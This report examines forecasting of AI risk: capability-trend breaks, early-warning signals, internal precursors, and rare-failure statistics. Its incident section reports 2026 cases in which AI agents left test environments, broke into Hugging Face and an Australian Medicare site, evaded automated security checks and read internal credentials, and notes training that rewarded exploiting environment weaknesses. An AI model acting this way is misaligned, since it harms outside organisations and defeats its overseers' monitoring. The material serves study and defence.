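Six months after the break, the gap was still small compared with the uncertainty in a single score. For example, Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a range from 129 to 139. Scores from several models can reveal a trend that one score cannot, but forecasters have to wait for companies to release those models.

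METR's measurements show a similar pattern. It originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, which *METR time horizons now 10x year* converts to 3.3-fold growth per year. METR noted then that progress might have sped up in 2024, but that estimate rested on six data points. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about 17-fold growth per year.

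The stronger evidence therefore came nearly two years after the estimated break. In that time, the longest time horizon in the METR data that Epoch AI used rose from under nine minutes to almost five hours.

Part of the apparent acceleration also came from a change in the test. With its earlier set of tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

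Forecasters can react sooner by using only recent models, but the estimates are then unstable. In February 2026, akimakimov's personal newsletter, *AGI Progress Journal*, estimated a doubling time of 100 days since 2024 and 45.5 days over the latest six months. The first implies 13-fold growth per year and the second about 260-fold. Six months of data cannot show whether the trend had changed again or a few strong models happened to be released close together.

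*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index, directly tests this trade-off. The researchers simulated AI scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. They raised an alarm when the fitted trend after a break was more than twice as steep as the trend before it. With moderate noise and every model speeding up, detection took two to three months. With eight times as much noise, it took about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, as might happen if one company made a breakthrough.

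The method raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulated records in which nothing had changed, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. When applied to real scores, it found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, just short of the alarm level. It would therefore have missed the one acceleration that Epoch AI has since found on several measures.

Change-point analysis also has inherent limits. Epoch AI did not look for breaks near either end of its record, because a line through one or two points can take almost any slope. This excludes the most recent months, which matter most for a warning. A trend may appear to level off because models can already complete the hardest tasks available. A capability trend would not change if a model became more willing to deceive people without becoming more capable.

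*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a jump in computing power could produce the same break in the trend of AI progress as AI-assisted research. To tell these causes apart, researchers could check whether computing power had changed and whether scores on AI research tasks were rising especially fast. Faster progress might justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because other risks would also arrive sooner.

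If AI is causing a speed-up in AI progress, the measured trend will be out of date. Each model's score reflects the research help that earlier models gave. By the time testers have measured the speed-up, the company already has a better model to help build the next one.

### Warning signs from ecology and climate science

Ecologists and climate scientists have tried to detect some transitions before they happen. They study systems with more than one stable state, such as drylands that can be either covered in plants or almost bare. As conditions gradually worsen, the plants take longer to recover from each drought, until they no longer recover. Researchers call the slower recovery *critical slowing down*.

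A simple model shows why slower recovery leaves a statistical trace. Suppose a system is a distance x from its usual state and returns at a rate of kx, while small random shocks keep disturbing it. Without further shocks, a disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt) over time t. If k is 1 per week, the disturbance halves in about five days. If k falls to 0.1 per week, halving takes about seven weeks.

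Slower recovery lets the effects of shocks accumulate. In this model, the variance of x is proportional to 1/k, so it increases tenfold when k falls from 1 to 0.1. The correlation between measurements a week apart, called the *autocorrelation*, is e^(−k), which rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Researchers therefore take a long series of measurements, remove any slow trend, and calculate the variance and autocorrelation over a moving window. If both keep rising, the system may be approaching a transition.

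Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues report in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions* (2025) that statistical warning signs of a transition have a fairly good record in ecology, climate science, medicine and social science. But these signs are less reliable when spatial patterns influence the transition, as patches of vegetation do in drylands. Dylewsky and colleagues trained neural networks to detect warning signs in three simulated systems. The networks worked well on their training systems but sometimes did no better than chance on a new one.

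Rising variance can also be a false alarm. *Echoes Before Collapse* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) simulated six systems under two conditions. In one, the system slowly approached a transition, while in the other its stability stayed constant but the random shocks grew larger and then smaller again. Variance rose in both, and in most of the six systems it distinguished the two conditions about as well as chance.

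Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues looked for *flickering*, in which random shocks push a system back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one. A neural network distinguished flickering from ordinary noise much better than variance did. On real measurements, it detected flickering before two changes in the body temperature of hibernating dormice and before southern Ethiopia became drier several thousand years ago. It missed flickering in two other dormouse records. The researchers also point out that some transitions occur without flickering first.

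Neither sign appears when one large disturbance moves a stable system into another state. A stable system is like a ball in a valley. If the valley slowly becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after each nudge. But if someone kicks the ball over the hill while the valley is as deep as ever, its recovery from earlier nudges won't have slowed, so there is no warning. This is true whether the disturbance is a rare random shock or a deliberate act from outside.

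For a hospital or a power company, the release of a much more capable AI model is an outside shock. Analysts could not predict it from records of how these organizations recovered from earlier attacks. Statistics on recovery times could help detect a slower decline, for example if a network took longer to recover from each attack because its defenders were increasingly overworked. Even then, analysts would have to check whether the defenders were weakening or the attacks were becoming more severe.

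AI capability scores are even less suitable. They rise from one model to the next instead of fluctuating around a stable state, so there is no recovery to measure. There are also few of them. Epoch AI had 17 record-setting models in four years, while Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues trained their detectors on series of at least 5,000 measurements.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can also look inside a model for signs that an ability is about to appear. A language model contains many *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. One type, the *induction head*, lets a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Mrs Okafor" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next. Induction heads depend on a *previous-token head*, which records what came just before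 each word. Because the previous-token head forms first, Howe used it to predict when the ability to copy repeated sequences would appear.

Howe trained 30 small two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. All of them learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10, a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, or about 15% of the training needed to reach it. A rule based on overall training error was equally good at ranking the models by when they learned to copy, but it gave only 50 steps' notice.

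All 30 models learned to copy at similar times, so the 0.977 correlation between alarm and ability makes the task look harder than it was. A forecaster who always guessed step 6,525 would have been off by at most 875 steps. The alarm was still a clear improvement on that guess. In 15 models that Howe had not used to set the forecast range, the ability always appeared within a predicted window of 300 steps.

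To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn to copy. Ten of them saw text with no repetition, and the alarm never went off. With only ten trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Howe then fixed the alarm rule before testing it on two new set-ups, one with a wider model and less repetition and one with a different artificial language. The ability to copy appeared within the predicted window in 19 of 20 models, and there were no false alarms in six models that could not learn to copy.

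The simple rule failed in a language designed to produce false alarms. In this language, knowing the previous token helped a model predict the next one even when nothing repeated. Even models that could not learn to copy therefore formed previous-token heads, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten of them. Howe corrected this by also requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. The combined rule gave no false alarms in those ten models and a median of 1,900 steps' warning in the ten that did learn to copy.

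The 975-step interval also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. When Howe halved the rate, the interval more than doubled. A rule based on the fraction of steps completed worked better. Across 80 models, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to the new ability, so an alarm at step 5,000 would predict the ability at about step 5,950. In a final test at a new learning rate, all five models fell within the range Howe had set in advance.

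If this proportion held for a large model that gained an ability at the end of a 90-day training run, the developer would have about two weeks' notice. That would be enough time to pause and test the model, if the developer was measuring the right component. But nobody has shown that the proportion holds for large models or other abilities. Howe's checks on public models with up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) support only the order of events. In three model families, the precursor appeared before the ability to copy.

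Howe's work on grokking gives a reason for caution about new training methods. A forecaster tuned to avoid false alarms gave a median of 10,400 steps' notice on ordinary training runs. When Howe changed the training method, this notice collapsed because the forecaster had relied on features of ordinary training to rule out false alarms. A simpler measure of what the network had learned kept working but was more prone to false alarms. In another set of runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms below 5%, because networks that never learned the rule showed stronger signs of progress than networks that were about to learn it.

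Howe, the study's only author, ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions publicly before each test and reported those that failed, which makes the results more credible, though no outside body held the records.

Applying the method to a leading model would be much harder. Researchers knew which component to watch because they had already studied how models copy. They have not explained most dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, as well. Developers also train a leading model only once, so they cannot compare 30 runs or easily train versions in which a dangerous ability is impossible. Howe suggests building a library of models blocked in this way, which developers could at least start at a smaller scale.

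Internal evidence could be especially valuable if a model hides its intentions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that behavioural training and testing can miss such deception. They also think it unclear whether current methods of studying a model's internal workings can catch it. Detecting that a model has begun to deceive its developers is much harder than predicting when it will learn to copy.

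### Choosing what an alarm should trigger

The three methods differ in when they can give a warning, how often they mislead and what their users have to know first.

| Method | Lead time | False alarms | What must be known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point analysis | None; a delay of 2–3 months in favourable simulations and nearly two years for the 2024 break | 14–54% of simulated records with no change | A consistent series of scores from before and after the break |
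| Early-warning statistics | Some notice if stability declines gradually; none for a sudden shock | Variance was near chance when shocks grew but stability did not change | A stable state, and frequent measurements of movement around it |
| Internal precursors | About 16% of the time to the new ability in small models | None in 33 blocked models with a suitable rule; 10 of 10 with the simple rule in the misleading language | Which component comes before the ability, and how it behaves when the ability cannot form |

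An unreliable alarm can still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. Suppose progress accelerates in one in ten of the periods a developer examines, and change-point analysis detects every acceleration but also gives a false alarm in 38% of the other periods. Only about 23% of its alarms would then be real. A developer could reasonably respond to each alarm with a week of extra tests, but would find it hard to justify a six-month pause. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likewise recommends using such alarms to prompt further investigation instead of treating them as proof.

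Lead time also limits which responses are possible. Two weeks' notice during training might let a company delay a release, but it would be too short for a hospital to replace its computer systems or a legislature to pass a law. Measures that take years have to begin before any of these methods could give a warning.

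## Whether defences have kept pace so far

Gradualists expect people to notice small failures and correct them before larger ones happen. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside computer systems often enough to give a first idea of how long it takes to notice and correct such failures. Defenders also have limited time, because an ability that only a few developers control eventually becomes available to anyone, including people who want to misuse it.

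### How long a capability stays with a few developers

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models *closed*, so each company sets the terms of use and can monitor users, refuse requests and withdraw a model. Other developers publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, defenders have about six months to prepare before attackers can use the abilities of today's best models without safeguards.

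Epoch AI estimates that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. An 8-point gain would take about six months at the index's average growth rate since the 2024 break in its trend, which is 15.5 points a year. Either closed models improved unusually fast in early 2026 or the four-month estimate is a little low. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag closer to eight months.

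For cyberattacks, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on short tasks and a model from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3, as of October. These ranges overlap, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing.

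On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for the closed model Opus 4.6, so an attacker could make more than twice as many attempts on the same budget. However, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results probably overstate what any of these models could do against a well-protected company.

In April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI says it cannot predict from its estimate when open-weight models will match them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide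 margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Defenders can lose even a long head start if they publish security fixes before delivering them to users, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw and exploit it until the update arrives. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. To protect users, software developers would have to shorten the interval between publishing a fix and delivering it, however far open-weight models trail closed ones.

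### How long failures go unnoticed

According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into hundreds of systems run by companies and governments in Australia and the United States in 2026. Two of OpenAI's cases have detailed timelines.

The first involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents did much of this within 13 hours.

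In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The break-in began two weeks later. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

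Hugging Face detected the attack itself and published what it knew on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that its own agents were the attackers.

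The second case took much longer to emerge. On 19 June, an agent that OpenAI had told to research medical spending broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. Staff checked the relevant inbox once a day and found the message about 36 hours later.

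| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The affected organisation knew | By 16 July, from its own detection | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| The organisation stopped the attack or closed the site | Two days after detecting the attack | 15 September |
| OpenAI's role became public | 21 July | 24 September |
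| Days from break-in to publicity | 10 | 97 |

Better detection would have shortened only part of the 97 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to report it. Services Australia then took five days to confirm the flaw and close the website, and the public learned of the breach nine days later. Some of the delay seems to have been due to policy. OpenAI's reporting rules, published in September, put cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, according to Tom's Hardware (*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

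The breaches by Anthropic's Claude models also took months to become public. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that they occurred in misconfigured tests dating back to April and that the company disclosed them on 30 July.

Outsiders still depend on developers for much of this information. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, to examine the Hugging Face attack independently. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company limited their review to the events of 7–13 July. The review therefore did not cover OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June.

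METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding detection by people. This is a problem for future detection because people cannot read billions of runs and must rely on automated checks to choose which to examine. During the same period, agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

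### How long a response takes

The quickest response came from the victim, Hugging Face, which ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It had help from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, so the spread of AI abilities can benefit defenders as well as attackers. But a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Unlike Hugging Face, most hospitals do not employ AI engineers.

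Defenders were already slower than attackers to adopt AI before these incidents. Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that attackers used AI widely while defenders made limited use of it, especially for fixing flaws and deploying the fixes. The experts they surveyed expected AI to keep favouring attackers, though by a gradually shrinking margin.

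OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in training models that the company planned to release. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, four weeks after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. This gave OpenAI a specific problem to correct, as gradualists would hope. In September, however, it announced another pause in training its most advanced models because of safety concerns. Either its first corrections were incomplete or it had since found problems that it had missed.

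Governments work on a longer timescale. Australia set up a taskforce in response to the Medicare breach and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. New York's law on the most advanced models also takes effect that year. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is more than 17 months after the Medicare breach. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they will pass the best closed models of June 2026 well before then.

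A law already in force may not cover a particular failure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But this duty applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says that the main attacker at Hugging Face was a research model it had never released. In the United States, the federal government relies on voluntary cooperation. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that developers can choose to let intelligence agencies screen new models before release, and that President Trump has signed orders limiting state regulation. The White House's framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

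Emergency plans could help before new laws arrive, but governments have mostly prepared for other kinds of crisis. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) matched the powers and resources a government might need to a range of AI disasters. In their pilot, existing institutions could partly cope with AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks but were much less ready for an AI system that escaped human control. That scenario could require up to 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated, with no substitute for any of the 12. If each independently had a 90% chance of working when needed, the chance that all of them worked would be only 28%.

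The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one, so its results are tentative. Mengesha and colleagues also give a historical reason to plan for many scenarios. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

### Limited harm, missed warnings

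AI agents have so far done modest damage by the standards of ordinary cybercrime. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records in Australia. By contrast, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that a 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank exposed data on about 9.7 million people. In 2024, an attack on the electronic prescription service MediSecure affected about 12.9 million people and helped push the company into administration.

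Gradualists can also point to how OpenAI responded to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) brought in outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the attack, and then published a technical report that embarrassed the company. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the necessary remedies are less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose. The Medicare case partly supports this. Some of the delay came from an inbox that staff checked once a day, and Services Australia can fix that with an ordinary procedural change, by checking it more often.

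However, limited harm is weak evidence of how well defences worked. A co-founder of Hugging Face said that the intruder looked through cybersecurity data and ignored what a human attacker could have sold. OpenAI says its agents were trying to complete their tests. A criminal with the same control of a server might have stolen customer data or demanded a ransom, so the losses were small in large part because of what the agents happened to be looking for.

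The two OpenAI cases also went wrong in different ways. Before the Hugging Face attack, people saw warning signs and did not act on them, as Barak had feared. Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for weeks. More monitoring would have helped most in the Medicare case, while in the Hugging Face case people needed clearer authority to stop a test when a warning appeared.

Even Kapoor, a leading gradualist, thinks AI could give attackers a temporary advantage over the next few years because defences need time to adapt, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency summarising an article in WIRED. This is compatible with his argument for resilience, since he and Narayanan describe a similar period in the early history of the internet.

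In an October 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, researchers tried to prepare for a major terrorist attack carried out with AI by conducting a "pre-mortem", in which planners assume that a disaster has happened and work out how it could have happened. They counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that there were credible risks of such an attack "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

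Casper's view sounds much more urgent than the forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median answers imply roughly a one-in-six chance of an AI-driven event with more than 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. Part of the difference is definitional, because Casper's financial threshold is a hundred times lower and he also counts serious injuries. He gave no probability and stressed that nobody can say an attack is a few months away.

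Casper expects an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with weak safeguards. He considers the best protections for closed models, including screening requests and monitoring users for suspicious patterns, quite strong. Open-weight models are much harder to protect, and he says a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 versions that people have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. He expected open-weight models to match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, which would cause disruption. He didn't expect the disruption to last forever, and he thinks governments should aim to make serious incidents rarer and easier to survive. His recommendations are close to Kapoor and Narayanan's, although he is more worried about the next two years.

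### What failure to adapt would look like

A rise in reported incidents would not by itself show that defenders were falling behind. If agents broke into 100 systems a year and developers found 20 of the break-ins one year and 80 the next, reports would quadruple even though the danger had not increased. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old runs, and a company that had not searched would have had less to report.

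Delays between break-in and discovery are more useful, but recent ones will always look short. A break-in on 1 October that took 97 days to become public, as the Medicare breach did, would not appear in the figures until 6 January. At the end of December, analysts would see only the autumn incidents that had become public quickly and might wrongly conclude that detection had improved. They could avoid this by allowing the same time for late discoveries from each period, then comparing the share of incidents discovered within, for example, 30 days.

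The most direct evidence that defences were failing would be repeated incidents with a cause investigators had already identified. OpenAI knows that its training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses. If it corrects this and later agents still learn the same behaviour from similar rewards, the correction has failed. New routes into outside systems would be harder to interpret, because agents might have become more capable or testers might have started looking in more places.

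It would also be a bad sign if victims discovered a growing share of break-ins before developers did, because developers can see what their agents are doing, while victims see only the results. To check this, investigators would need to know when each side noticed each incident. Developers could share their dates even if they had to keep the technical details secret.

Whether defences keep pace with misuse depends on how long organisations take to fix known weaknesses compared with how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a hospital that needs a year to replace a vulnerable system would be exposed for five to eight months to attackers with the abilities of today's best closed models. If the hospital could replace the system in less time than the lag, it would be protected before open-weight models caught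 up. If replacement still took a year while the lag shrank, the hospital would be exposed for longer, even if no attacker had yet taken advantage.

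## How to estimate rare, extreme events when the regime may change

An attacker who can send a model thousands of requests needs only one of them to work. Developers therefore have to estimate the frequency of failures so rare that their own tests will probably miss them. Statisticians can do this fairly well while the regime stays the same. When the regime may change, forecasters also have to judge how likely the change is and how dangerous the new regime would be.

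### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

If a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or three million failures in a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) showed how to get more information from the same test.

Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary. If someone sends the same request 10,000 times, the model may refuse 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's *elicitation probability*. It can be much higher for some requests than for others, even if the model refuses all of them on the first try. The forecast takes four steps:

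1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity. For example, the highest score among 1,000 requests counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 score.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, and convert the result back into a probability.

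The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of outcomes more extreme than any yet observed. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values from very different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, so they call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies ln p by the same factor, which is two-thirds in the invented example below.

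| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But a million requests would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 15 tries.

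Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method on Anthropic's models, using requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the highest ten, gave an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

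Small probabilities can also accumulate over many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%, although a single request would be of little use to an attacker.

### Cheaper measurements and hidden failures

Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeating every request takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other words.

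*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer. The method matched direct testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It samples from a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered copy gives 100 harmful answers in 500 tries, and each of those answers is 2,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. The original's probability of a harmful answer is then 100/500 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Testing the original directly 500 times would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answers.

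Angell and colleagues also showed how misleading it can be to test only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to several small open-weight models. When limited to their most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

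Innocent changes of wording also affected the risk. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised Llama's probability of a harmful answer from 1.4 in ten million to 1.4 in a thousand. A developer who tests only one version of each request can therefore be wrong by a factor of 10,000, however precisely they measure that version. Angell and colleagues found that measurements on 30% of the reworded requests could predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But all 7,725 rewordings came from 309 original requests, so the two groups were probably much more alike than test requests and real requests would be.

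*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the Gumbel-tail method works only if the highest scores stay on a straight line all the way to the forecast and the test includes the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million is very dangerous, a test of a million prompts has only about a 1% chance of including one, and a line fitted to the other scores would not reveal the danger. Ten billion prompts after release would include about 100 of these dangerous prompts.

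Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on toxic prompts that real users had written, and the forecast was too low for all of them. They measured only whether an answer began with an offensive word, which is a mild harm, but the underestimates are still worrying. Jones and colleagues had found that their method more often overestimated the risk on the requests they generated.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to fail more predictably. In two artificial tests, guarding a password and avoiding traps on a grid, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 and also reduced the worst risks. However, a model trained to improve a risk score may learn to fail in ways the score does not capture, such as revealing the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked longer answers for this and found no leaks from the trained model, while the original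 had leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers. Their first attempts to use the method on the toxic prompts ruined the models' ordinary answers, and a gentler version reduced the forecast error on those prompts by a factor of about three.

### What has to stay fixed

Each of these forecasts applies to one model, one population of requests and one measure of harm. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define tail risk in terms of all three in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate prompts from random combinations of words and word fragments, then search in stages for increasingly long or repetitive answers. If one prompt in ten passes the first stage, and one in ten of those remaining passes each of the next two, the probability of reaching the final level of severity is 1 in 1,000. The method can work with as few as 200 tests.

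Eshra and colleagues got substantially different estimates when they changed either the model or the way they generated prompts. Real users do not send random words, so the researchers describe the results as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

After a release, all three conditions can change. Developers replace their models every few months. Users find new purposes for a model, and attackers drop requests that fail and build on those that nearly work. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of requests can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the number of requests is large enough. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, and they extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a factor of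 a million.

The measure of harm can also stop matching how systems cause harm. Angell and colleagues scored single answers from models that do not reason at length. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage through long sequences of actions, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of harmful single answers would have been little help in estimating that risk.

### How the shape of the tail changes the answer

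Extreme value theory can also estimate how large a loss might be. The analyst chooses a high threshold and studies only the losses above it. If X is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold, a common formula is

P(X > x) = (1 + kx)^(−1/k)

Here x is measured in units of the scale, which is set to 1. A higher *shape parameter*, k, means a *heavier tail*, so very large losses are more likely. As k approaches zero, the formula approaches e^(−x), and the probability falls very quickly as x grows.

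| Shape parameter k | Chance of exceeding 1 | Chance of exceeding 3 | Chance of exceeding 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 37% | 5% | 2 in a billion |
| 0.1 | 39% | 7% | 1.7 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 16% | 0.8% |

An analyst with 50 losses above the threshold would expect two or three to exceed 3 if k is near zero, and three or four if k is 0.1. Nobody could reliably tell these cases apart, yet the chance of a loss exceeding 20 is about 8,000 times higher when k is 0.1. That chance differs by a factor of four million between the first and last rows.

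The usual way of fitting the formula estimates k with a standard error of roughly (1 + k)/√n, where n is the number of losses above the threshold. With 50 losses and an estimate of 0.1, the 95% interval for k runs from about −0.2 to 0.4. A negative k means that losses have a maximum. If k were −0.2, the maximum would be 5 and a loss of 20 would be impossible, whereas if k were 0.4, a loss that large would have a probability of 0.4%.

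AI forecasters are in a worse position than this analyst. They have no agreed set of comparable losses, and none of the curves that Freitas-Groff fitted to deaths in AI incidents passed a goodness-of-fit test.

### Why a single estimate can mislead

Epidemics provide a longer record. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million, because a few enormous epidemics account for most of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the formula to epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths and estimated that k was 1.62.

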